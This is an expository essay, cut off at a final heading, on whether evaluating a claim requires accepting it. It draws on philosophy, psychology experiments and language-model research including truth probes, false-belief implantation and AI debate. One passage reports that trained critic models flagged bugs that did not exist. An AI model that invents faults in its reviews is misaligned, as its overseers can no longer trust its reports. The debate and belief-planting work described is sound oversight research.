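# Whether an AI system must endorse a claim in order to evaluate or verify it

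## What it means for a model to represent, accept or check a claim

Large language models are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and most then get further training in answering questions. People use them to check facts, grade exam answers, review arguments and look for mistakes in other models' work, all of which involve reading claims that may well be false. Whether humans have to accept a claim in order to judge it is an old question. It now has practical importance for models, because a model that accepts every falsehood it reads, or can't fairly judge claims it firmly rejects, will do these jobs poorly.

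The claim that the British singer Ed Sheeran won the gold medal in the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics is false, because the American sprinter Noah Lyles won it. A model can do at least five things with this claim.

A model can do several things with a claim such as "Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres in Paris." It can represent the claim, holding it in a form that later processing can use, without yet taking it to be true or false. A model that does this can answer the question "who won, according to this sentence?" It can suppose the claim to see what follows: if Sheeran won, Britain had one more gold medal than the official table shows. Its conclusions then remain conditional on the claim. If the model accepts the claim, it drops that condition and uses the claim as an ordinary premise, so it includes Sheeran when asked for a table of British gold medallists. It can endorse the claim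 by asserting it as true in its own voice. It can also check the claim, for instance by comparing it with the official results, and output a verdict, in this case "false".

Checking can mean evaluating, verifying or investigating. A model evaluates the Sheeran claim by judging its merits, verifies it by testing it against a standard or evidence, and investigates it by gathering new evidence. A model without internet access can still do a good deal of evaluating.

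In all of these cases, the system takes a different attitude to the same proposition, which is what a sentence says and what it shares with its translation into another language. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing both the proposition and the attitude. The same proposition could be a belief, a goal or a supposition, and the system would behave very differently in each case. Finding the concepts "Sheeran", "gold" and "100 metres" active inside a model therefore shows little about the model's attitude, since it might be denying the claim.

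It also seems possible to accept a claim without believing it. A defence lawyer can take the client's innocence as a premise throughout a trial while privately doubting it. Philosophers disagree about how different acceptance and belief are. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* describes acceptance as a practical attitude that varies with context, but still classes it as a kind of belief.

### Four questions in one

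People who argue about whether a system must endorse a claim to evaluate it are often answering different questions.

A checker does not have to represent the claim it checks. A three-line script can mark "Ed Sheeran" as the wrong answer to a question about a race by comparing it with the entry "Noah Lyles" in an answer key, although nothing in the script represents a race.

Whether a checker must accept a claim before it can judge it is a question about the order of events inside a system, and experiments can provide evidence about that order.

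A model that outputs "false" seems to endorse a different claim, that Sheeran did not win. If the verdict reads "does not match the reference", the model endorses less, because the reference could be wrong.

To check one claim, a model may have to rely on others. For example, to reject the Sheeran claim using a results list, it has to rely on the list and on the assumption that the officials awarded only one gold medal.

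Even if every check rests on premises that the checker accepts, the claim being checked need not be one of them. And even if every verdict is an endorsement, a verdict of "false" endorses the claim's negation, which doesn't show that the checker had to accept the claim.

### How researchers decide what a model believes

Experiments on these questions need some way to tell whether a model believes a claim, but the word "believes" is contentious when applied to a machine. Chalmers proposes a looser notion that avoids the dispute over minds, under which even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. Much experimental work also uses "belief" practically, as shorthand for a model stating a claim across contexts, reasoning from it, defending it when challenged, and representing it internally the way it represents known truths.

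The cheapest test is to ask. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turn the answer into a number. A model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so one can put the question "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probability of all the ways of assenting, $as(p)$, and of all the ways of dissenting, $ds(p)$. The model's strength of belief in $p$ is then

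$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model assigned a probability of 6% to "yes" and its equivalents, 54% to "no" and its equivalents, and 40% to evasions, its strength of belief in the Sheeran claim would be 0.06 / 0.60, or 0.1, because the calculation excludes evasions. The measure captures only what shows in a model's answers, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it would fail for a model able to lie.

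Rewording the question helps a little, but more demanding tests look at what a model does with the claim when nobody mentions it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in models, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. They then asked a model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. If the model has really accepted the claim, it should affect all three answers. They also challenged the models directly. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns of conversation. Finally, they applied truth probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as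 input.

These tests can give different results. Slocum and colleagues planted claims in a model using only a persuasive system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The model used the claims in its work, and a standard truth probe scored all but the most blatantly false ones as true. But the model often gave them up in debate, which looks like acceptance without belief. A researcher who had run only the oven test, or only the probe, would have missed this.

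### How a truth probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists, which are called the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token.

1. Collect statements whose truth is beyond dispute and label them true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "[x] is larger than [y]", because they wanted sentences that the models would almost certainly get right.
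2. Run each statement through the model and record the activation $h_i$ at one layer, at the last token, which is usually the full stop. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last position can draw on the whole sentence.
3. Subtract the average activation $\mu$ of the whole set, which leaves $\tilde{h}_i = h_i - \mu$.
4. Find the direction that separates the true statements from the false ones. Marks and Tegmark's simplest recipe takes the mean of the true activations minus the mean of the false ones, $\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use logistic regression, which looks for the direction $w$ that brings $\sigma(w \cdot \tilde{h}_i)$ as close as possible to 1 for true statements and to 0 for false ones. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from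 0 to 1.
5. Run a new statement through the model, centre its activation in the same way, and multiply it by the direction. A positive score means "true" and a negative one "false".

In a toy case with two numbers per activation, the true statements average (3, 1) and an equal number of false ones average (−1, 1). The overall mean is (1, 1) and the direction is (4, 0), so only the first number affects the score. The Sheeran sentence's activation is (−0.5, 2). Subtracting the mean gives (−1.5, 1), and the score is 4 × (−1.5) + 0 × 1 = −6. Since $\sigma(-6)$ is about 0.002, the probe classes the sentence as false, without anyone having asked the model a question.

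There is fairly good evidence for using the last token. For concept directions in general, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares it with two ways of pooling scores over all the tokens; the last token did significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. The right layer depends more on the kind of claim. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts work almost perfectly from the early to middle layers, whereas probes for arithmetic only start to work much later. They also found that instructing a model to assess a statement's correctness changes the direction itself, so a direction fitted while a model merely reads sentences may not be the right one for studying how it checks them.

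*How High Is 0.6?*, an October 2026 re-examination of published probes, tests whether probes only pick up quirks of wording by comparing them with a classifier that sees only the words. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish vocabulary, that classifier has an accuracy of 0.49, no better than chance, while Marks and Tegmark's probes reach 0.97 on two sizes of model. Wording can't account for that gap, although probes fail on some other transfers and critics dispute what they measure.

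### When an internal state counts as a belief

A good probe shows that something inside a model correlates with truth, but calling it a belief requires more. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four standards for doing so, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

To count as a belief, a model's state should first be accurate, meaning that it tracks the truth on matters where one would expect the model to know it. Talk of belief is useful only if a model's true beliefs help explain why it does so well. But accuracy can't be sufficient, because on any usable set of test sentences truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

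Coherence requires that the state respect logic and meaning. A model that registers "Paris is in France" as true should register "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the result. A researcher can apply this standard without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model will not register it as both even and odd.

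Uniformity requires a model to encode its beliefs the same way across subjects, so that a probe fitted on claims about cities also detects beliefs about plants or job candidates. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this standard is partly for the researcher's benefit, because a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that no one could decode.

The last standard, use, matters most for the question of acceptance. It requires the model to draw on the state when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end, and the advice switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, the model was using that state as a belief.

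Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment of this kind on a narrower task. They asked a model to label statements about Spanish words as TRUE or FALSE, and shifted its activations along a direction fitted on statements about cities. On their scale, 0 means that the shift had no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the shift scored 0.85 from false to true and 0.97 from true to false. This is strong evidence that the model uses this internal state to label statements, but weaker evidence about whether the same state guides advice, code or plans. Herrmann and Levinstein note that comprehensive tests of use across tasks do not yet exist.

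Philosophers add that belief, unlike imagining, has truth as its standard of correctness, which probe scores do not measure. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of imagining that one is head chef at a French restaurant. There is nothing wrong with imagining this, but a false belief that one is head chef is defective, however much it helps one's confidence in the kitchen. They conclude that a model trained only to predict text probably has no beliefs, because its internal states serve their purpose whenever they help predict the text, whether or not they are true. Later training that rewards truthful answers could change this, though they admit that human raters can only reward what they take to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein are less worried by the training goal. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many domains as a means to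 that end.

Whoever is right, the distinction between supposing a claim and believing it matters for interpreting experiments. A model will produce the same revised medal table whether it believes Sheeran won or only supposes so to work out the table, but only the belief is a mistake.

Four competing views of checking lead to different predictions. If a system can check a claim without accepting it, a model should be able to judge claims it rejects about as competently as claims it accepts, and reading a falsehood should not change its other answers. If understanding a claim already means accepting it, a model should treat what it has just read as true by default, and should err towards belief whenever something interrupts the checking. If a verdict is only the evaluator's own belief, a model's verdicts should follow what it already believes, even when the prompt supplies a reference answer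 that contradicts it. If checking needs no belief at all, changing the model's beliefs should not change its verdicts, as long as it applies the same rules to the same evidence.

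## The view that a claim can be checked without being accepted

In the Fourth Meditation (1641), Descartes separates considering a claim from accepting it to explain why people make mistakes. He divides judgment between two faculties. The intellect only perceives ideas and, strictly speaking, makes no errors. The will affirms an idea, denies it, or does neither. People make mistakes because the will has a wider scope than the intellect, so they can affirm things they don't clearly understand. His remedy is to withhold judgment until the truth is clear, so a person can examine a claim without accepting it.

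Descartes's example is whether the mind and the body are one thing or two. He has no reason yet to favour either answer, so he feels free to affirm one, deny it, or make no judgment. But he can't help judging that he exists, because seeing this so clearly gives his will a strong inclination to assent. Considering a very clear claim is therefore almost inseparable from accepting it, although Descartes insists that perception should still come before assent. Most claims that need checking are unclear, so they can easily be considered without being accepted.

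The view that a claim can be checked without being accepted rests on what Descartes noticed in his own mind while doubting. Spinoza disagreed, and thought that understanding an idea already involves affirming it.

### Frege's argument from questions

In *Negation* (1919), the German logician Gottlob Frege drew the same distinction without relying on introspection. He starts from yes-or-no questions, such as whether $(21/20)^{100}$ is greater than $\sqrt[10]{10^{21}}$. Hardly anyone can tell at a glance, but a person has to understand the question before working out the answer. (The first number is greater, at about 131.5 to 125.9.) Frege calls what they understand at that stage a thought, which is roughly a proposition. Being true can't be part of the thought, because then understanding the question would amount to answering it.

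People must also be able to understand a question when its answer is no. Frege points out that trial by jury would be a silly arrangement if the jurors could not all understand the same question and then agree to answer no.

In an unpublished fragment of 1897, Frege distinguished three acts that a plain statement combines. Thinking is grasping a thought, judging is inwardly recognising it as true, and asserting is communicating that recognition to someone else. A person can grasp a thought without judging it true, or judge it true without asserting it.

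Conditional sentences give the argument more force. Take Frege's example of a murder trial, in which a juror is certain that if the accused was in Rome at the time, he is innocent. The juror may have no idea where the accused was or who committed the murder. Frege counts three thoughts here (the if-clause, the main clause and the whole) but only one judgment, since the juror has judged only the whole to be true. Now suppose a witness proves that the accused was in Rome. The juror can reason:

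$$p \rightarrow q, \quad p, \quad \text{therefore } q$$

This inference works only if $p$ expresses the same thought in both places, yet the juror asserts it only in the second. So asserting $p$ must be something a person does with the thought, beyond what the sentence means.

Frege adds the caveat that nobody can infer anything from a false thought by itself, only from a true thought that has the false one as a part. Someone who reasons from a falsehood "for the sake of argument" is establishing true conditionals.

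### A claim that is used and never believed

The classic proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it, shows how this works.

1. Suppose that $\sqrt{2} = a/b$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and the fraction is in lowest terms, so that they share no factor larger than 1.
2. Squaring both sides and multiplying by $b^2$ gives $a^2 = 2b^2$. So $a^2$ is even.
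3. The square of an odd number is odd, so $a$ must be even. Write it as $a = 2c$.
4. Putting this into $a^2 = 2b^2$ gives $4c^2 = 2b^2$, and hence $b^2 = 2c^2$. So $b^2$ is even, and $b$ is even too.
5. Now both $a$ and $b$ are divisible by 2, which contradicts the supposition that they share no factor larger than 1.
6. No such fraction exists.

Steps 2 to 5 depend on the supposition, but a mathematician who knows it is false can still write them honestly, because each line is short for a true conditional, such as "if $\sqrt{2}$ were a fraction in lowest terms, then $a$ would be even". Frege imagines a teacher who begins such a proof with "Suppose a were not equal to b". A beginner protests that this is nonsense because the two are obviously equal, mistaking a false thought for a meaningless sentence.

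The proof rests on claims the mathematician accepts, such as that the square of an odd number is odd and that every fraction reduces to lowest terms, but the supposition isn't one of them. In the conclusion, the mathematician endorses only the supposition's negation. This fits Frege's view that to answer "no" is to judge the opposite thought true, rather than to perform a separate mental act of denial.

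### Relying on a claim without believing it

The proof uses its supposition for only a few lines, but longer checks can require a firmer commitment. An auditor who suspects that last year's closing balance is wrong may still have to take it as given to test this year's transactions.

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described this kind of commitment in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), and Alston builds on his account in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true when one considers it. Accepting it means having a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context, whether or not one feels it to be true. *Mind and Supermind* describes such a policy as a commitment to act in a certain way. People choose what to accept, but they can't acquire a belief by deciding to.

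Alston gives the example of the captain of an American football defence who thinks, from experience, that the other team will most likely send a runner through the middle. The captain isn't sure, since nobody can be, but the defence has to line up somehow, so the captain accepts the prediction and positions the players accordingly. Alston regards this acceptance as a stronger commitment than adopting a working hypothesis, which a person can act on without accepting.

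Alston disagrees with Cohen on a point that matters for testing language models. He thinks someone who believes a claim tends to say yes when asked about it, feel that it is so, believe what seems to follow from it, use it as a premise, act as if it were true, and be surprised to learn that it is false. In his view, acceptance brings all of these tendencies except the feeling, in a less confident form.

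If that is right, most behavioural tests for belief in a model can't distinguish belief from acceptance. Asking the model, or watching whether a claim affects its code and budgets, detects tendencies that belief and acceptance share, and nobody knows how to test a model for the feeling. Changing the context offers a better clue, because a policy adopted for one task should lapse when the task changes or when someone challenges the premise directly. The models that Slocum and colleagues persuaded of false claims through a system prompt fit this pattern, since they often gave up those claims in debate.

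### Investigating a question one has already answered

The argument so far is that a checker need not accept the claim. In *Inquiry and Belief*, Friedman (2019) makes the stronger argument that someone investigating a question ought not to believe any complete answer to it.

Friedman's argument begins with what makes something an inquiry. A detective investigating a bank robbery drives to a suspect's house and knocks on the door. An actor shadowing the detective to prepare for a role could do the same things without caring who robbed the bank, but only the detective has that question open. Friedman calls states of mind in which a question is open "interrogative attitudes", and they include curiosity, wondering and deliberating.

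Friedman then considers three versions of a murder case involving the fictional Inspector Morse. In the first, Morse wonders who shot a doctor in Oxford and tries to find out. In the second, Morse shot the doctor himself and spends the day asking questions to avoid suspicion. It would be strange to call him curious about who did it, since he is only pretending to investigate. In the third, Morse is innocent, but an old enemy has planted false memories and evidence that convince him he is guilty, so he again only pretends to investigate. Because Morse has a false belief about who the killer is, rather than knowledge, she concludes that belief is enough to conflict with inquiry.

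She considers the conflict a kind of incoherence, like believing both a claim and its negation. People can be incoherent in this way, especially when they momentarily forget what they believe, but they ought not to be. She thinks this explains why it sounds so bad to say "Morse killed the doctor, but I wonder who killed the doctor." Her norm forbids only the combination of believing and inquiring, and doesn't specify which one to give up. It also allows a person to collect more evidence to convince a stubborn friend.

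The obvious difficulty is that people double-check things they already believe. Friedman answers that a fully rational double-checker first drops the belief, typically by suspending judgment, and then reopens the question.

Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?*, finds it implausible that checking an answer suspends knowledge of it. In one of her cases, Riley solves an algebra problem in an exam, gets $x = 15$, and so knows the answer. With time to spare, Riley puts 15 back into the original equation to make sure. Woodard sees no reason to say that Riley stopped knowing the answer while checking it. She also compares two students who both know many of the answers. Alysha, unlike Brad, prepared well and has time to check her work. If checking suspended knowledge, Alysha would be worse off than Brad while she checked. Woodard explains that people can want more than knowledge, such as certainty, a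 belief that will survive new evidence, or to know that they know.

*Inquiring and Making Sure* (Haziza, 2023) offers a way to keep the idea that inquiry aims at knowledge, even though people double-check what they already know. It argues that pursuing an aim one has already achieved can be rational, and that a person who double-checks is making sure that they have knowledge. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* goes further, proposing that anyone who receives strong enough evidence about the quality of their own evidence should check the claim again.

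Woodard's argument about Riley seems stronger. The check is a good one because putting a wrong number into the equation would almost certainly have exposed the error. Riley's belief that $x = 15$ does no harm as long as it isn't one of the premises. A belief becomes a problem when it influences the check, and Friedman rightly notes that people tend to favour evidence that supports what they already think. Neither side holds that a person must believe a claim in order to investigate it. They disagree about whether someone who already believes the claim must give up that belief.

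### Asserting a sentence and reading it aloud

Frege distinguished grasping a thought from asserting it, and researchers can test a counterpart of this distinction in language models. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though both halves could be true together, since it often rains without a given person knowing. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, which the second half then denies. The oddness goes away if the speaker is only reading the words aloud.

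*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families detect this. The researchers built sentences from 200 simple propositions, told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely said one of the sentences, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models ranked the sentences as people do, saying yes most often to coherent sentences, less often to Moorean sentences, and least often to outright contradictions. Rewording the sentences generally didn't make the models more likely to say they made sense.

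The researchers then changed the situation so that Robin's teacher has asked each student to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet has "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The models were far more likely to classify the sentence as making sense in this setting. The researchers used two controls to test whether the classroom setting alone was responsible. One was a sentence that makes sense in any setting, and the other was a Moorean sentence whose first half Robin had not read from the worksheet.

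| What Robin says in class | Change in "makes sense" answers, with reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet sentence, "but I don't believe that" | +53 points | +40 points |
| A coherent sentence ending "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The classroom setting had almost no effect on the controls when reasoning was switched on. It helped them somewhat when reasoning was off, so part of the 40-point rise probably comes from the setting itself. Even so, most of the models clearly treated reading a sentence differently from asserting it.

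Zheng and colleagues asked each model what Robin might say in 12 different situations, and also which of those situations she might be in, given what she had said. If a model interprets Robin by considering what she would say in each situation, its two sets of answers should match, but for most of the models they didn't. In one situation, Robin has seen good evidence that a claim is true but a gut feeling makes her believe the opposite, like someone on a glass walkway who knows it passed inspection and still expects the floor to give way. Most of the models ruled out the Moorean sentence when asked what Robin might say in that situation, yet when told she had said it, they thought she might well have been in that situation. Reasoning made this kind of mismatch more common in every family of models.

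The models' written reasoning suggests that they applied a remembered rule. When they saw the sentence without any context, they rejected it in 70% of the reasoning traces by naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. They never reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was entitled to say. A rule like this gives the right answer in textbook cases but can mislead elsewhere. In cases like the walkway one, where the sentence makes sense, Claude Haiku cited the rule every time and based its answer on it about half the time. Zheng and colleagues treat the traces as further behaviour to study, because what a model writes need not match how it reached its answer.

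The result is useful but indirect evidence about acceptance, because the models were judging what Robin's words committed Robin to. A model could do that perfectly and still treat "the side gate is closed" as true in its own later answers, just because it had read the sentence.

### Debaters and critics

Some methods for supervising AI systems depend on a system being able to argue for a claim without accepting it. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue opposite answers to a question in front of a human judge, so that people can supervise systems that know more than they do. The debaters take turns, each can attack what the other has said, and training rewards whichever one the judge picks. A debater assigned the wrong answer doesn't need to believe it, just as a mathematician doesn't need to believe that $\sqrt{2}$ is a fraction to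 assume it in a proof by contradiction. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so the true answer tends to win.

The judge also has to follow a well-made case for a falsehood without accepting it. In a promising early experiment, Khan and colleagues let debaters read a story that the judges could not see (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). Human judges answered 88% of the questions about the story correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

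Evaluating a claim is harder when the judges already have strong opinions about it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested this with disputed factual claims on subjects such as COVID-19. Judges who read a debate were more accurate than judges who consulted a single AI adviser. The gain was larger for people with mainstream views than for sceptics, so debate did not cancel out the judges' prior beliefs.

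The debaters' beliefs seem to matter too. In *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and colleagues asked models which side of a subjective question they preferred, then had them argue for one side or the other. The models were more persuasive on the side they had preferred, although their arguments for the other side were rated better in direct comparisons. These questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the effect helps judges reach the truth. It would presumably help when the debaters' beliefs are true, but if both debaters shared a false belief, the one assigned the truth would be at a disadvantage. Role-play experiments address the separate question of whether a model still represents a claim as false while arguing for it.

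A trained critic has a simpler job because it only has to look for faults in a piece of work. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had people insert mistakes into code written by a model and describe each one as if they had just found it. They then trained a critic model using human ratings of its criticisms. The critic can raise an objection before anyone has decided whether the code is wrong, and someone else judges whether the objection holds. That separate judgment matters because the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

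## The view that understanding a claim already means accepting it

In Part II of his *Ethics* (1677), the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza argued that to have an idea is already to affirm something. Descartes had thought that assent was a separate act. For Spinoza, a person can't think of a triangle, for instance, without affirming that its angles add up to two right angles. He thought that a child who imagined a winged horse, and had nothing else in mind, would believe it was there, because the child would have no reason to doubt it. Adults have other ideas that rule the horse out, so they don't believe in it. On his view, even suspending judgment takes no act of will, because the person has only noticed that they don't understand the matter well enough.

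The American psychologist Daniel Gilbert turned this into a hypothesis about the order in which people process information. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the mind to a library that holds mostly nonfiction. The librarians could put a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on everything else, so that a book without a tag is one that nobody has read yet. They could save a lot of work by tagging only the fiction, but then a new novel would pass for fact until somebody read it. Gilbert thinks the mind saves work in this way:

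1. On understanding a claim, a person represents it as true.
2. If they have time and attention to spare, they assess it.
3. If the claim fails, they mark it as false. If it passes, they leave it as it is.

Marking a claim as false takes effort, so it can fail, and then the person goes on treating a falsehood as true.

In *The Architecture of Belief* (2010), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends a bolder version of this view, arguing that people cannot entertain a claim without believing it, and that they believe it by reflex, without weighing its plausibility. In *Belief*, a forthcoming chapter, Porot and Mandelbaum suggest that the mind has no mechanism for accepting claims. On their account, every thought starts out accepted, and only rejecting it requires a mechanism.

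Anyone who reads that clouds are made of cotton candy will protest that they never believed it. Mandelbaum replies, as Bongiorno (2021) explains in *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions*, that a belief is a state with a certain role in guiding inference and action, and people can't observe that role by looking inward. On this view, someone who considers both the cotton-candy claim and its denial must believe both. Mandelbaum accepts this, and supposes that people store beliefs in separate fragments, so they can hold contradictory beliefs without bringing them together. Peters (2017) notes in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief* that Mandelbaum and Gilbert reserve the word "endorse" for conscious affirmation. They say that people accept whatever they understand, and may or may not go on to endorse it.

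Spinoza doesn't seem to have thought that rejecting an idea takes much effort. In his account, an adult rejects the winged horse simply by having contrary ideas, and most adults have plenty of those. The Spinoza scholar Steinberg traces the modern theory, in which rejection comes later and takes more effort, to Gilbert's work in the early 1990s. Some of the experiments that count against Gilbert's theory fit Spinoza's rather well.

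### Interrupting people while they learn

One view is that people accept a claim in the act of understanding it and can reject it only afterwards. The other is that they understand it first and then decide whether to accept or reject it. Both views predict the same beliefs once people have finished assessing the claim, so an experiment to distinguish them has to present a new claim and keep people from assessing it.

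Gilbert and colleagues tested this view with 35 students at the University of Texas. A computer showed each student 28 definitions of supposedly Hopi words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The words were nonsense, so nobody could use prior knowledge. Each definition stayed on the screen for 8 seconds, and the word "true" or "false" usually followed. Sometimes a tone sounded three quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by choosing "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

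| Definition and answer | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| False, remembered as false | 55% | 35% |
| False, remembered as true | 21% | 33% |
| True, remembered as true | 55% | 58% |
| True, remembered as false | 22% | 17% |

The tone lowered the students' accuracy on false definitions by 20 points and did not lower it on true ones, as Gilbert had predicted. They weren't just answering "true" whenever they had forgotten a word, because when asked about words they had never seen, they answered "false" 8% of the time and "true" only 3%.

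The result is famous, but the data behind it are limited. Each student saw only two false definitions with an interruption, and the rise in "true" responses to false definitions, from 21% to 33%, just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .067). Only 12 of the 20 percentage points lost from correct answers went to "true". The other 8 must have gone to "no information", "never seen" or no answer, as one would expect if students had understood a definition without deciding whether it was true.

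In *Believe It or Not: On the Possibility of Suspending Belief*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) suspected that the nonsense words were responsible. If you learn that a twyrin is not a doctor, you still don't know what a twyrin is. You can only remember the definition with a note that it is false, and an interruption can easily make you forget the note. But learning that someone doesn't own a television suggests what sort of person they are.

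To test this, they showed 20 Princeton students a series of faces, each with a statement about the person and a label saying whether it was true. Some statements, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", were uninformative when false. An interrupting tone again made students remember these falsehoods as truths. The tone had no such effect on statements that were informative when false, such as "this person owns a television". Gilbert could reply that people reject informative falsehoods quickly and had finished before the tone sounded, which is possible because the students had four seconds with each statement. But then people can easily reject a large class of everyday claims, and the bias towards "true" is much narrower than the theory suggests.

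Nonsense words also prevent people from using what they know. Peters describes experiments by Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) using statements people already have firm views on, such as "Soft soap is edible". Distracting people while they learned these statements did not lead them to accept the false ones. They might still have accepted these at first and corrected themselves when the test question reminded them what they knew. To rule this out, the researchers added statements participants had not seen before and sometimes allowed very little time to answer. The time limit hurt performance on the new statements but had only a moderate effect on the ones read under distraction, which participants had apparently already judged.

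In another of these experiments, three words flashed one after another and formed a true or false statement. Participants only had to decide whether the third word was spelled correctly. They were slower and made more mistakes when the right answer clashed with the truth of the statement, for example when a correctly spelled word completed a falsehood. They seem to have rejected the false statements within a fraction of a second and without trying.

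The result hardest for Gilbert to explain comes from a preregistered replication of his own Hopi experiment. In *Plausibility matters* (2022), Vorms, Harris and colleagues repeated the study with claims that varied in plausibility. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible claims, which people seemed to represent as false from the start. An earlier summary, *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (2019), describes a full reversal, in which people more often mistook falsehoods for truths when claims were plausible, and truths for falsehoods when they were implausible. If acceptance comes before any assessment, as Gilbert holds, plausibility shouldn't affect it. Spinoza's view could accommodate the result, since an implausible claim is one that clashes with ideas a person already has.

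### Warnings, and claims without a label

If people merely assume that most of what they hear is true, a warning should stop them from assuming it. Gilbert and colleagues tested this with 20 female students, who watched video clips of smiling men and learned which smiles were genuine and which were fake. The fake smiles supposedly came from men whom the experimenters had made sad and then asked to smile. When a second task interrupted the students, their accuracy on fake smiles fell from 65% to 35%, while their accuracy on genuine ones hardly changed (60% and 65%). It made no difference whether the students learned that a smile was fake before or after seeing it. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people may be unable to adopt a sceptical default, even when they have good reason to. Porot and Mandelbaum, however, concede that people in a sceptical frame of mind seem able to reject information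 quickly.

The students in the smile study could answer only "true" or "false", which may have produced part of the effect. Peters reports that Street and Kingstone (2016) ran a similar experiment with clips of people who were lying or telling the truth. Participants who had to choose between "truth" and "lie" leaned towards "truth", but those who could also answer "unsure" did not. This is a good reason to discount the smile study, but a weaker reason to discount the Hopi study, where students had two other answers available.

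Gilbert's theory also covers claims with no label. In a third experiment, 30 students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, including that it has white fur. A computer then showed them sentences and asked them either to judge whether each was true or just to read it as fast as possible. Students correctly rejected false sentences such as "Glarks have brown fur" 83.1% of the time, but only 75.5% of the time if they had speed-read the same sentence about ten seconds earlier. For true sentences, speed-reading first raised accuracy from 91.6% to 95.9%. So speed-reading a sentence made students a little more likely to call it true later.

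Porot and Mandelbaum connect this kind of result with the illusory truth effect, the finding that people rate a claim as truer after seeing it repeatedly. Repetition even raises ratings for "The Earth is a perfect square". They think the simplest explanation is that exposure causes belief. But familiarity can slightly raise a sentence's rating without leading anyone to use it as a premise in reasoning or planning.

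Hasson and colleagues tested unlabelled claims more directly. They used the fact that people recognise a word faster when something they have just read brings it to mind. Sixteen students saw a man's face with a statement such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best". A string of letters, such as "optimist", then appeared for a quarter of a second, and the students had to decide whether it was a word. On average they took 626 milliseconds when they knew the statement was true, 698 when they didn't yet know, and 721 when they knew it was false. If understanding the statement meant accepting it, they should have been about equally fast in the first two cases. Instead, their times for statements of unknown truth were closer to their times for false statements. The study was small, but it bears on the theory's central claim and doesn't depend on memory.

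If the tagging system marks only falsehoods, people should be especially good at remembering that a claim came from a liar. In an experiment that Peters describes, Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) had participants read statements from Hans, who always told the truth, Paul, who never did, and Fritz, who told the truth half the time. Participants who knew this beforehand were equally good at remembering which statements came from Hans and which came from Paul, but much worse at remembering which came from Fritz. They seem to have marked both truths and falsehoods and left the uncertain statements unmarked. Bongiorno notes that Nadarevic and Erdfelder later ran experiments similar to Gilbert's and got very different results, though Asp and colleagues defend the theory in an unpublished paper.

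### Falsehoods that change a decision

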